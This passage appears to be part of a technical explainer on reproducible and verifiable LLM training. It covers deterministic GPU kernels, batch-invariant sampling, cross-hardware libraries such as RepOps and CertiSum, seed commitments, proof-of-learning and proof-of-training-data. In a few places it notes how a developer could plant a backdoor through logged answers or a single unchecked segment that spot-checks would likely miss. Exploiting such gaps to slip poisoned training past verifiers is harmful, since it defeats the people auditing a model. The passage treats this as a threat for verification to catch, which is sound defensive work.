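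Achanta's deterministic backward pass ran up to 1.84 times as fast as the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and its successor. On an H100 GPU, it was also up to 1.05 times as fast as the fastest nondeterministic kernel. The gradients were bit-identical in repeated runs and didn't depend on which other texts were in the batch. These results suggest that deterministic attention doesn't have to be slow, but they don't measure the slowdown from making a whole cluster deterministic, which also requires making the sums between GPUs repeatable.

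### Keeping the data the same

Even with fixed arithmetic, a second run won't repeat the first if it reads different examples. Suppose a job has eight examples and uses four per step. With two workers, a typical loader gives examples 1–4 to one worker and 5–8 to the other, so the first batch is 1, 2, 5, 6. With four workers, each gets two examples and the first batch is 1, 3, 5, 7. A loader can avoid this by selecting the batch first, here 1, 2, 3, 4, and then dividing it among the workers.

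Developers using Zephon, the loader that keeps batches identical across GPU counts, specify the mixture and order of the data separately from the operations that turn text into batches. PyTorch describes a test in which a billion-weight model trained on 16 GPUs for 150 steps, then resumed from a checkpoint on 8, 32 or 64. The resumed runs' loss curves differed with a standard loader but coincided with Zephon, which also produced batches whose SHA-256 hashes all matched those of the original run.

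When the team trained the model from scratch on 20 billion tokens with a standard loader, using 8 to 64 GPUs, its scores on two benchmark suites varied by up to 0.82 and 0.64 points. With Zephon, they varied by 0.05 and 0.011. Even when the batches match, the weights can differ, because the GPU count still affects the order of additions. If a machine fails, a developer who needs bit-identical results has to replace it and resume with the original layout.

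A developer can test whether the checkpoints save everything a restart needs by stopping a run, resuming it and comparing its hashes with those of an uninterrupted run.

### Batch invariance

Repeating a reinforcement learning run requires both a repeatable training program and a repeatable sampler, the program that generates the answers the model trains on. Samplers process many answers at once, and the number in progress at any moment depends on timing. A kernel that always gives the same result for the same batch can therefore give different results for the same answer when the rest of the batch changes.

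Thinking Machines demonstrated this by multiplying one row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row, which were sums of products as large as a million, differed by up to 1,669. They also gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

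With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines used one kernel configuration for every batch size. This was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. For attention over a long text, kernels have to split sums into pieces to keep the GPU busy. Ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces according to how much other work there is, while the batch-invariant kernel fixes their size. For example, it always splits 1,000 keys into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. In a test with an eight-billion-weight model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with a better attention kernel.

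DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels for sampling. One handles each text on a single processor, and the other spreads a text over several processors when there is too little work to fill the GPU. Both add in the same order, so switching between them doesn't change the result. DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own and stopped splitting sums in most cases. It reports that its version is at least as fast as the usual split method in most major cases.

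Batch invariance also lets the sampler and the training program compute the same probability for each token. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, explain that the probabilities otherwise differ because the sampler produces one token at a time while the training program processes answers in batches.

In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through training when the program did not correct for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the program reweighted the answers to correct for it, and also when the two programs matched bit for bit. So successful training doesn't require exact agreement, although a theorem about the run may require it.

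Several open-source projects now offer samplers and trainers that match each other or give repeatable results. vLLM (2025) demonstrated exact agreement between its widely used sampler and TorchTitan, PyTorch's program for training language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a rival sampler built on Thinking Machines' kernels. The vLLM project's guide to vime, a reinforcement-learning program, combines Megatron's deterministic mode with repeatable sampling. Users following the guide first uninstall FlashAttention-3, and the example trains a small model with half a billion weights.

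### Regenerating the answers or storing them

A developer can also store the sampled answers and treat them as data. DeepSeek's sampler logs every token as soon as the model produces it, mainly so that it can resume interrupted answers.

Starting interrupted answers again from scratch would bias the training data. Suppose half of all answers take one minute to write and half take ten, with a 5% chance of interruption each minute. About 95% of the short answers then finish without interruption, but only 60% of the long ones do. If the program replaces interrupted answers with fresh ones, about 61% of the finished answers are short, and the model learns to write shorter answers. DeepSeek notes that regenerating each answer from the same seed would also avoid this bias if sampling were deterministic and batch-invariant, but it would mean repeating the work done before the interruption.

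When someone repeats the run, the training program can read the stored answers from a file, so the sampler doesn't have to be repeatable. The answers take up little space. A billion tokens at four bytes each come to four gigabytes, although some training methods also need the probabilities that the sampler computed.

But a log doesn't show who wrote the answers. A developer could add answers designed to plant a backdoor, and a repeat run that read them from the log would reproduce the backdoored model exactly. With bit-identical sampling, a checker can load the checkpoint, regenerate an answer from its seed and compare it with the logged one. If the sampler and the training program agree bit for bit, the check can be faster. One pass over a stored answer gives the probabilities at every position, which the checker can combine with the seed's random numbers to work out which token the sampler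 should have picked.

Some text has to come from a log in any case, because models now train on tasks in which they run programs or search the web, and a website may return something different the next day. This is one reason DeepSeek records every command and its result. The strongest arrangement is therefore to store everything and also make the sampler repeatable, so that a checker can test the part of the log that the model wrote.

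### Testing, and finding the first difference

The last task is to run the job twice and compare a hash of the weights and the optimizer's running averages after every training step. Comparing losses, as AMD did in its DeepSeek-V4 tests, is easier but can miss small differences. For example, the race condition at ByteDance at first changed the loss so little that a log with four decimal places didn't reliably show it.

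A short test can also miss rare faults. If a fault changes the result in one step out of 1,000 on average, a test of 100 steps misses it about 90% of the time, and a test of 3,000 steps about 5% of the time. Developers can make tests more demanding by disturbing the timing. Achanta, for instance, reversed the order in which processors picked up their work, and every bit stayed the same.

When the hashes differ, the developer has to find the operation responsible among the millions in a run. OpGuard, a debugging tool by Zhou and colleagues, records a short fingerprint of each operation's results in both runs. The runs may order some operations differently or use different software versions, so OpGuard matches operations by meaning rather than by time. It then reports the first place where the two runs don't agree bit for bit.

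This works only if the developer has already removed the harmless variation. Otherwise the first mismatch will probably be an ordinary rounding difference, and the developer won't be able to pick out a real bug later in the run. At ByteDance, the tool reduced debugging from days to minutes, which gives developers a reason to make runs repeatable even if they don't care about proofs.

### One artifact for each cluster

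After these steps, the recipe and a full description of the cluster together identify one trained model. Anyone with access to that cluster can repeat the run and compare hashes. A match links the model file to the declared procedure, but the developer may still have trained with several layouts and picked this file from the results.

Outsiders rarely have the same cluster as the developer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a finished model can give different outputs on different GPUs with the same prompt and software. An outsider who repeats the training on other chips will therefore probably get a different hash even if the developer was honest. To confirm the result, the outsider would need access to matching machines, or the developer would have to train with arithmetic that gives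 the same bits on different hardware, as Gensyn did for Open-1B.

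## Reproducing a run on different machines

Developers can get the same bits from different kinds of chip in three ways. They can make every machine add in the same order and round in the same way. They can make the sums exact, so that the order has no effect. Or they can train with ordinary GPU software and have the checker imitate that GPU's arithmetic on another machine. The first two methods must be built into the training software before the run starts and usually slow the run down, while the third leaves the extra work to the checker.

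### One order on every machine

Gensyn used a fixed order of summation for Open-1B, which it released in September 2026. Every operation in the run goes through Gensyn's RepOps library, which computes each sum in the same order on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs and returns identical bits on all of them.

Chips also round differently, so Donaghy and colleagues chose one convention for each difference, usually the behaviour of the least capable machine. For example, RepOps replaces subnormal numbers with zero on every machine because Apple GPUs do. It never fuses a multiplication with an addition. It also has its own versions of functions such as exp and tanh, as Arun and colleagues describe.

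Even taking an average can give different results on different machines. To divide by 6, a CPU divides directly, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a stored, rounded value of 1/6. With three significant digits, 8 ÷ 6 gives 1.33, but 8 × 0.167 gives 1.34. Open-1B's software avoids this mismatch by multiplying on every machine.

RepOps uses a *counter-based* random number generator, which computes number i directly from the seed and i, whereas an ordinary generator computes each number from the state left by the previous draw. The millionth starting weight is therefore the same whether one processor draws all the weights or thousands share the work.

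RepDL, a library that Xie, Zhang and Chen described in 2025, has a similar aim. According to Yang and colleagues, it enforces a fixed order of operations and correct rounding. A correctly rounded function returns the representable number nearest to the exact answer, so any two correct implementations give the same result. Rhyner and colleagues list RepDL as working in 32-bit format, with no reported figure for its overhead.

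Identical bits also matter for yes-or-no decisions during training. For example, Open-1B skipped five steps whenever the gradient norm exceeded 5, which happened twice.

### Replaying 48 GPUs on one device

To repeat a cluster's training step on one device, a checker needs the same examples and the same order of addition between GPUs. Open-1B's data form a single sequence of numbered windows (W₀, W₁, W₂, ...), each 4,097 tokens long. The seed and the list of data files determine the whole sequence. One random generator picks the source of the next document, such as web pages, code or mathematics, and others shuffle the files and documents within each source.

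The program divides the windows among GPUs only after this, so, as with Zephon, the number of GPUs doesn't change the batch. It assigns them in turn, so with 48 GPUs, GPU 0 gets W₀, W₄₈, W₉₆ and so on. Most steps used 1,152 windows, or 24 per GPU.

The gradients then add up in three stages:

1. Each GPU processes its windows in portions of four and adds up the portions' gradients in order.
2. The eight GPUs in a machine exchange pieces of their gradients, so that each GPU has all eight contributions to its share of the weights. It adds them from GPU 0 to GPU 7.
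3. The six machines combine their totals g₀ to g₅ in pairs, as ((g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃)) + (g₄ + g₅).

The exchange in stage 2 moves numbers without adding any, so its timing can't affect the result.

The replay program does each GPU's work in turn. It computes the gradient for GPU 0, adds the one for GPU 1, and so on, until it has g₀. It keeps g₀ until g₁ is ready, adds the two, and keeps that total until it has g₂ + g₃, so it never has to store all six machines' gradients at once. Then it updates the weights. Gensyn's program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary CPUs.

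Based on the speed Gensyn measured on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and about 2.4 years for the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many people to check a few steps each.

The pairing in stage 3 assumes six machines, and the replay program takes the original layout as an input, so the layout is part of the recipe. In the notation w = F(D, r), F includes the instruction to add gradients as 48 GPUs in six machines would. Someone who trained Open-1B on four machines without imitating the original six would group the gradients differently and probably get a different model.

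During training, the program hashed the data, weights, optimizer averages and gradients after every step. The run stopped and restarted several times, each time from the latest checkpoint, so the cluster computed some steps twice. Donaghy and colleagues checked the restarts by comparing the hashes from these repeated steps. They report no results from replays on other hardware, and Rhyner and colleagues note that there are also no results from replays on a different number of devices. Gensyn has published the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone with suitable hardware could try such a replay.

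### What the fixed order cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared three versions of the same training program, with hashing turned off in all of them.

| Version | Tokens per second, 8 GPUs | Tokens per second, 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, bfloat16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, bfloat16 | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit integers (used for Open-1B) | 42,100 | 217,500 |

Open-1B's version was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap narrowed partly because the slow network between the machines slowed PyTorch more, so a better network would probably widen it again. Hashing took about six seconds per step. With hashing on, as in the real run, the 48 GPUs processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Gensyn expects to remove nearly all of the hashing overhead by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

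The 8-bit version is faster because tensor cores can multiply 8-bit integers and add the products as 32-bit integers, which gives the same total in any order. With bfloat16 inputs, different kinds of tensor core round differently, which probably explains why reproducible bfloat16 is so slow. Open-1B therefore relies partly on exact integer sums, including in its attention kernel, which adds up the gradients of the queries in 64-bit fixed point.

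The 8-bit format made the model worse. When Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same batches in bfloat16 with PyTorch, the loss ended about 0.2 nats lower. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so Open-1B gives correct tokens about 18% less probability on (geometric) average than the bfloat16 model does. The number format caused this drop in quality, not the fixed order. A developer could avoid it by using reproducible bfloat16, but training would take 8.8 to 12.2 times as long as with PyTorch.

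The slow training also limited how much data Gensyn could use. Gensyn trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as were used for the comparable model OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

Gensyn has a commercial interest in showing that this method works. Arun and colleagues explain that the company runs a market for computing power and needs a way to check the work of suppliers it doesn't trust. It also has a crypto token, and Trail of Bits' *Gensyn Buyback-and-Burn Vault* (2026) reviews the security of software for buying the token back. Because the speed figures are unflattering, this interest is a bigger concern for the claim about other hardware, which still has no published results.

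Donaghy and colleagues also describe RepOps as proprietary. Checkers who can't read its kernels can confirm that two machines compute the same function F, but not that F is the training procedure in the theorem.

### Sums that are already exact

FoldAttention makes the order of addition irrelevant in attention. A more general method is to add in a very wide register, so that rounding happens only at the end. Yang and colleagues mention a 2,098-bit register, which is enough to add double-precision numbers of any size exactly. But Rhyner and colleagues cite a library of this kind whose matrix multiplication takes up to 16 times as long as an ordinary one.

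CertiSum, which Rhyner and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids most of this overhead. It uses a 4-bit number format called MXFP4, whose products are so coarse that their sums in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic often need no rounding. CertiSum checks which sums are certain to be exact and recomputes the others.

In MXFP4, blocks of 32 numbers share a scale, which is a power of two. Each number is the scale times one of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign. Measured in halves of the scale, these are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. A matrix multiplication computes sums of products of such numbers, Σ a_k b_k. If a row contains blocks with different scales, CertiSum measures all its numbers in halves of the smallest scale, so every a_k and b_k is still a whole number. The test is

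|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |a_K b_K| < 2²⁴ = 16,777,216

The 32-bit format has 24 significant bits, so it can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If a sum passes the test, adding any of its products in any order gives a whole number below 2²⁴, so nothing rounds. CertiSum also checks that the unit is neither too large nor too small for the format. The test has to use absolute values because a sum with a small final total can have a large intermediate one, as in the Python example with 10²⁰.

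Suppose a sum has 4,096 products and all the blocks have the same scale. Each product is at most 12 × 12 = 144 units, so the absolute values add up to at most

4,096 × 144 = 589,824

which passes easily. Now suppose the scales in one of the two rows differ by a factor of up to 32. The unit has to suit the smallest scale, so numbers in the largest blocks can reach 12 × 32 = 384 units. The bound becomes

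4,096 × 384 × 12 = 18,874,368

which fails. The sum may still be exact, because real products are usually much smaller than the maximum, but this bound can't prove it.

### Testing millions of sums cheaply

Adding up the absolute products for each output would take as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum instead records three statistics for every row while converting it to 4 bits: the sum L of the absolute values, the largest absolute value M, and the sum Q of the squares. The absolute products of rows a and b can't add up to more than the smallest of

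L_a × M_b, M_a × L_b and √(Q_a × Q_b)

For a = (3, 0, 12, 1) and b = (2, 12, 1, 4), the absolute products add up to 22. The three bounds are 16 × 12 = 192, 12 × 19 = 228 and √(154 × 165) ≈ 159. The smallest bound is about seven times the actual sum, but the threshold is so large that a loose bound is often enough.

If the first test fails, CertiSum computes similar bounds for each block of 32 and adds them up. If that fails too, it repeats the multiplication using absolute values, which gives the sum of the absolute products directly. If all the tests fail, it recomputes the output exactly by adding shorter pieces, using double precision, or using integers several words long.

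In training on web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the outputs that Rhyner and colleagues examined. But CertiSum skips the test where it would rarely succeed, mainly in attention and in computing weight gradients, and uses exact kernels there instead. These kernels did 46–68% of the arithmetic in a training step.

Exact sums also don't depend on how the work is divided among the GPUs, provided that the GPUs don't round before combining their results. If one GPU has 2²⁴ + 1 and another has −2²⁴, rounding both to 32-bit floating point first gives a total of 0 instead of 1. CertiSum keeps the partial sums exact until the end. It also assigns numbers to blocks by their position in the whole matrix, so splitting the matrix among more GPUs doesn't change the blocks' scales.

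Other parts of a training step still need common rules. Functions such as exponentials must return the same bits on every chip, so CertiSum uses shared lookup tables and correctly rounded versions for some of them.

### What CertiSum's tests showed

Rhyner and colleagues trained the eight-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, using one or four GPUs and two datasets. The loss was identical at every step, and so were the final weights and optimizer averages. When they used the chipmakers' own multiplication routines instead, the AMD and NVIDIA losses differed from the start, typically by about 1% and at most by 20%.

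Unlike this experiment, a second one split sums across GPUs, but only on AMD hardware. The run moved from one GPU to four, then to two, back to four and back to two, with a different layout each time. It still ended with the same bits as a run that stayed on one GPU. An otherwise similar program that did not use exact sums diverged right after the first change of layout.

These runs were very short. A 200-step run in the AMD–NVIDIA comparison processed about 819,000 tokens, less than a fifth of what Open-1B processed in one typical step. Rare events, such as a number outside the range the software can handle, might not appear in so few steps. But the guarantee also rests on a proof by Rhyner and colleagues that, under certain assumptions about the hardware and software, steps that pass all the checks give identical bits.

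Compared with similar 4-bit software without exact sums, CertiSum added 11.8–60.5% to the time of a training step for larger inputs and 15.4–77.3% for smaller ones. At the larger sizes it was still at least as fast as ordinary bfloat16 training, because 4-bit multiplication is much faster. These timings come from AMD GPUs and web text. Steps on source code took 16–22% longer, mostly because they needed more work on testing, repair and exact kernels.

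A chip's matrix units add several products at once, and one of the proof's assumptions is that the adder keeps at least 24 bits, counted from the top bit of the largest term. Chipmakers don't fully document the adder's precision, so Rhyner and colleagues say developers should test it on each platform.

### Imitating the original GPU

These tests can also reveal how a chip rounds in general. *HAWKEYE* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a program of the same name, built using such tests, that reproduces the results of NVIDIA's tensor cores on a CPU. The developer can then train at full speed with unmodified kernels, and the checker only has to know which GPU the developer used.

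Hawkeye feeds a tensor core carefully chosen numbers and infers the arithmetic from the output:

- *Grouping.* Some of the terms are huge and cancel exactly, and the rest are tiny. If the result is the same as when the huge terms are all zero, the chip adds that set of terms as one group, before any of the others. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation, only the running total and the first eight products passed this test, so the chip adds those nine numbers first and the other eight products afterwards. The newer Hopper generation adds all sixteen products and the running total at once.
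- *Precision.* The products are 1, −1 and 2⁻ᶜ, and c increases until the small number vanishes. On Ampere it survived down to 2⁻²⁴. Hopper keeps one more bit.
- *Rounding.* With 1 and −1 as before, the third product is three quarters of 2⁻²⁴. Rounding to the nearest value would give 2⁻²⁴. Ampere gave 0, so it cuts off the extra digits.

Other tests cover subnormal numbers and the conversion of the final result.

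In Hawkeye's model, a tensor core shifts all the numbers in a group to the exponent of the largest one, drops the digits that no longer fit, and adds what is left. In the earlier example, the numbers are 101, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and −100, and the machine keeps three digits. Because the largest number is 101, a machine that adds this way drops everything after the decimal point. It gets 101 − 100 = 1 in any order, while the exact total is 3.

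Tensor core arithmetic doesn't fit the usual formula fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ) with |δ| ≤ 2⁻²⁴. The error depends on the largest number in the group being added, which may be far larger than the result, and cutting off digits can cause twice the error of rounding to the nearest value. So a theorem that allows for rounding may not cover a run on tensor cores unless its proof uses an error bound that holds for them.

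Badash and colleagues compared Hawkeye with real GPUs on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, and every bit matched. The tests covered three generations of NVIDIA chips and three number formats. Other researchers have built similar models. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) checks its models against ten million random inputs, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends them to AMD's MI100, MI200 and MI300 series.

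Imitation is slow. Hawkeye took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple laptop chip. A typical step of Open-1B needs about as much arithmetic as 220,000 of these multiplications, so it would take more than four months. Badash and colleagues suggest that a GPU version would be faster, but they haven't built one. They also haven't reproduced a whole model, and they leave attention to future work.

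### Matching the library as well as the chip

A checker who can simulate a tensor core also needs to know how the software used it. Yang and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library splits long sums by moving pairs of +1024 and −1024 through the inputs. They then wrote kernels that add in the same order. On one NVIDIA GPU, the kernels' results matched the library's bit for bit for all but 60 of the 110,813 matrix shapes tested.

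A bug in NVIDIA's library caused the 60 exceptions. When Yang and colleagues multiplied two matrices of ones with 8,648 terms in each sum, every output should have been 8,648, but the library returned 8,640. It divided 135 full blocks of 64 terms among nine groups of threads and left out the last eight terms. PyTorch's usual multiplication function doesn't trigger this bug, but programs that call the library directly can. An exact imitation would have to leave out the same eight terms, and a theorem that allows any order of addition wouldn't cover the result.

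These kernels ran on the same GPUs as the library, so they don't yet make a run reproducible on different hardware. For that, a checker would have to combine this knowledge of the library with a model of the chip like Hawkeye's, and the published tests don't include this combination.

### Comparing kernels without running them

Developers who want a fixed order need to know whether two kernels follow the same one. Testing them on random inputs can miss a difference that appears only for some values. Yang and colleagues wrote a checker that compares the compiled programs instead.

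The checker reads the program line by line and records how each output depends on the inputs. Every number loaded from memory becomes a leaf of a tree, and every addition joins two branches. Since a + b and b + a round the same way, the checker sorts the two branches of each addition into a standard order before hashing the tree. Two kernels with the same hash add the same numbers in the same grouping. For example, sixteen numbers added in neighbouring pairs form the same tree whether four threads hold four numbers each or eight threads hold two.

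Yang and colleagues tested the checker on 51,152 compiled versions of 47 kernels for NVIDIA GPUs and on 4,500 versions for AMD GPUs. Whenever it classified two versions as equivalent, they gave identical bits on every test input. But it also classified some equivalent versions as different. For attention kernels, it found ten times as many groups of equivalent versions as there really were, so a developer who relied on it would reject many kernels that give identical results.

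The checker reads assembly code, which another tool then translates into machine code, and that translation can still change the order of additions. Yang and colleagues also compared each kernel only with others for the same manufacturer's chips. Even if the trees matched on an AMD and an NVIDIA GPU, the bits might not, because the two chips may round differently inside each matrix instruction.

### Choosing a method

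| Method | What can change without changing the bits | Cost | Largest reported test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps | The kind of chip, and the number of devices if they imitate the original layout | 5.2–6.8 times PyTorch's training time, before hashing | A full run: 1.61 billion weights, 400 billion tokens, one kind of GPU |
| CertiSum | The chipmaker and the layout | 11.8–60.5% more time per step at larger sizes | 200 steps of an eight-billion-weight model |
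| Hawkeye | The chip that the checker uses | Nothing for the developer, but very slow for the checker | Single matrix multiplications |
| Static checking | The version of a kernel, on one maker's chips | Nothing while training runs | 51,152 compiled versions |

For a new model in a 4-bit format, CertiSum looks like the best choice for speed. An extra 60% would add 18 days to a run that takes a month without exact sums, while a fivefold slowdown would add four months. CertiSum also gives the simplest function F to prove things about, because each sum is the exact total, rounded at the end. Its main weakness is that people have done so little training with it.

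The same test is of little use in bfloat16. Its numbers have eight significant bits, so a product can reach 255 × 255 = 65,025 units even if all the exponents are equal, and only about 258 products of that size fit below 2²⁴. For formats like this, a fixed order is more practical, and Open-1B shows that one can be kept for a complete training run. This approach suits small models whose developers want outsiders to check single steps on their own computers.

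Imitation is the only option for a model already trained on ordinary software, but it works only if the original run was deterministic. Even a perfect simulation of the chip can't recover the order of atomic additions. The checker also needs to know the GPU model, the library versions, the layout and the kernel used for each operation. Developers who want to keep this option open should train in a deterministic mode and record these details during the run.

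## Committing to the recipe and logging the run

A record made during training can connect a theorem to a model only if the developer can't rewrite the record after seeing the result. A *commitment* prevents this by publishing a dated hash that fixes data or weights without revealing them. A plain hash doesn't hide a short or predictable file well, because a reader can hash every likely version until one matches. So *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced, adds a random 256-bit string to each record before hashing it.

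| What to fix before the run | What the developer could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Code, hyperparameters and software versions | Describe a different procedure after seeing the result |
| Training data | Quietly drop or add documents |
| The rule that produces the seed, starting weights and data order | Search for convenient random draws |
| Parallelism layout and other execution choices | Try several layouts and keep one model |
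| How a verifier will check the run | Adjust the check until the model passes |

During the run, the developer logs what a verifier would need to repeat any part of it: the batches, the learning rate, the state of the random generators, every restart and, at intervals, the weights and the optimizer's averages. *ReplayAudit* links the records by hashes, which fixes their order. But a developer can also hash invented numbers, so a verifier still has to repeat some of the training.

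### Why the developer must not choose the seed

A developer who commits to a seed can't change it later, but may have searched for it beforehand. Such a search weakens a high-probability theorem. It can also take little compute, because a developer who cares only about the starting weights or the data order can examine millions of seeds without training a model.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, compute the seed from the data. With examples d₁ to d_a and a hash function H,

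s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ r)

The seed s determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated order, so the developer can't design an example for a particular moment in training.

The developer picks r, a 32-bit number, which allows several experiments on the same data. But it also lets the developer choose among about 4.3 billion seeds, which is too much freedom for a theorem that assumes a random seed. Fixing r at zero wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer could still get a new seed by adding a space to one document.

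A better seed includes a random number that nobody knows until after the commitment. *OVIG* (2026) uses a later block hash from a blockchain, or a public service that publishes random numbers, to decide which parts of a run to check. The same idea works for the training seed:

s = H(commitment to the recipe ‖ public random number published later)

The commitment should already include the layout, so that the developer can't pick a layout to suit the seed. The developer could also file 20 commitments and get 20 seeds. Someone outside the company therefore has to keep a list of every commitment, including those for abandoned runs, so that readers of the theorem can count the attempts.

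### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a log for settling disputes about who trained a model. Someone who steals a finished model has its final weights but not the intermediate ones. The log has four parts:

- the weights after every k steps, where k is the *checkpoint interval*
- the list of examples in every batch
- hashes of those examples
- the hyperparameters, network architecture, optimizer and loss function

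The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes a timestamp. If the data are private, the developer can publish only the hashes and hand over particular examples when the verifier asks for them.

The verifier first checks the initial weights. If the developer claims to have drawn them at random, a statistical test compares each layer's weights with the declared distribution. In the experiments, this test detected training after an average of seven steps on one dataset and one step on another. It can't rule out that the developer chose among many random draws, so the seed needs its own safeguard. If the run started from an earlier model, that model needs its own log, and so on back to a random start.

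Next, the verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the verifier loads the earlier weights w_t, checks the hashes of the logged examples, repeats the k steps and gets w′_{t+k}. The segment passes if

‖w′_{t+k} − w_{t+k}‖ ≤ τ

where τ is the *tolerance*, the largest distance that the verifier still accepts. It has to exceed the distance that hardware noise causes over k steps, or honest developers will fail. It also has to be far below the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. In *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a shorter account of the method, the researchers set it about 100 times below that distance.

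Jia and colleagues tested whether there was room between these limits by training image classifiers for 200 passes through the data, or 78,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, repeating a whole run from the same starting weights and batches produced a model 95.5% as far from the original as an independently trained one. Repeating single steps gave errors of only about 0.1% of that distance. PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the error for a whole run to 57%, but didn't help with a larger network on a harder dataset. Saving a checkpoint after each pass (every 390 steps) and repeating the run in segments worked better on CIFAR-10 than the deterministic operations did, without adding time or reducing accuracy.

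Rhyner and colleagues have repeated short training runs bit for bit on chips from two manufacturers. Jia and colleagues had earlier concluded that a verifier can't reproduce an entire run, which was true of their software in 2021. A tolerance for small differences is now mainly useful for runs whose developers didn't make the arithmetic exactly reproducible.

### Choosing which segments to repeat

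To save work, Jia and colleagues repeat only the segments in which the weights moved furthest, so a developer who knows this rule can tell which segments won't be checked. Selecting segments at random avoids this problem if the developer has already committed to the log. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a Merkle root of the checkpoints after each pass through the data. A random number generated afterward selects the segments to check, and the developer can delete the other checkpoints. This saves a lot of space, since storing Open-1B's weights every 100 steps takes about 2.4 terabytes, even without the optimizer's averages.

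Suppose a run has N segments, of which b would fail a check, and the verifier repeats q of them at random. As *ReplayAudit* shows, the verifier finds at least one bad segment with probability

1 − C(N − b, q) / C(N, q)

where C(N, q) is the number of ways to choose q segments out of N. Open-1B has 810 segments of 100 steps. If half of them were invented, ten checks would reveal this with probability 99.9%. If only eight were bad, 50 checks would find one 40% of the time. If only one was bad, 50 checks would find it 6% of the time.

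A spot-check can show that a developer did most of the declared work, which is what matters in a dispute over ownership or payment. But a theorem about the procedure usually assumes that every step followed the recipe. A single bad segment could be enough to plant a backdoor, and a verifier would have to repeat 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of finding it.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) gives a similar bound for changes to a single checkpoint. If one random sample of the committed values exposes a change with probability f, then q independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − f)^q, plus a negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography.

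### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues wanted a test that took little enough computation to run on every segment. They call any protocol that shows which data produced a model a *proof-of-training-data*. This is harder to achieve than proof-of-learning because it has to work against developers willing to use any feasible amount of computation to deceive the verifier.

Their test relies on the fact that a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen. They measure this for an example x and weights w by

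M(x, w) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on x

If the log is accurate, M should jump for a segment's examples at the checkpoint after the segment, then gradually decline. The verifier only has to run the model on these examples, which takes about a third as much compute as training on them. The tests need four sets of losses, each on 1% of the data, so they take 4 × 0.01 / 3, or about 1.3%, of the compute used for training.

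The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, M was highest at the checkpoint right after the matching data. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. Across models from 70 million to a billion weights, the pattern was clearer in the larger ones, and in the smallest it faded towards the end of training.

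The verifier can use the same measurements to test the data order. It samples examples that the log assigns to a segment and counts how many had a larger jump in M than the median training example. If the logged order were unrelated to the real one, about half of them would. With 100 samples, the chance of 70 or more would then be about 1 in 25,000. Because the seed ties the order to the exact dataset, a good match is also evidence that the developer declared the right dataset.

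A related calculation gives an upper bound on how much declared data the developer skipped. The verifier finds the jump size that 10% of held-out examples fall below. Examples the model trained on should rarely fall below it, while skipped examples should do so about 10% of the time. If 5% of a segment's declared examples fall below it, the developer skipped at most about half of the segment's declared examples. On GPT-2, this estimate distinguished full training from runs that skipped as little as 5% of a segment.

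Undeclared extra data are harder to detect, since the verifier doesn't have them and can't measure the model's loss on them. They may make the weights move unusually far in a segment, which gives the verifier a reason to rerun that segment. In the experiments, adding 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more from a different source, produced a visible spike. Choi and colleagues say their tests miss small additions, so the method can't yet find inserted backdoors.

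The method also requires the data in advance to compute the seed. It can handle several large datasets in sequence, with a new seed for each, but not reinforcement learning, because the training text doesn't exist in advance. The verifier needs access to the data, weights and code. The tests are heuristics that worked on the cases the researchers tried, but the researchers don't claim to have proved the tests secure.

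### Different data, same weights

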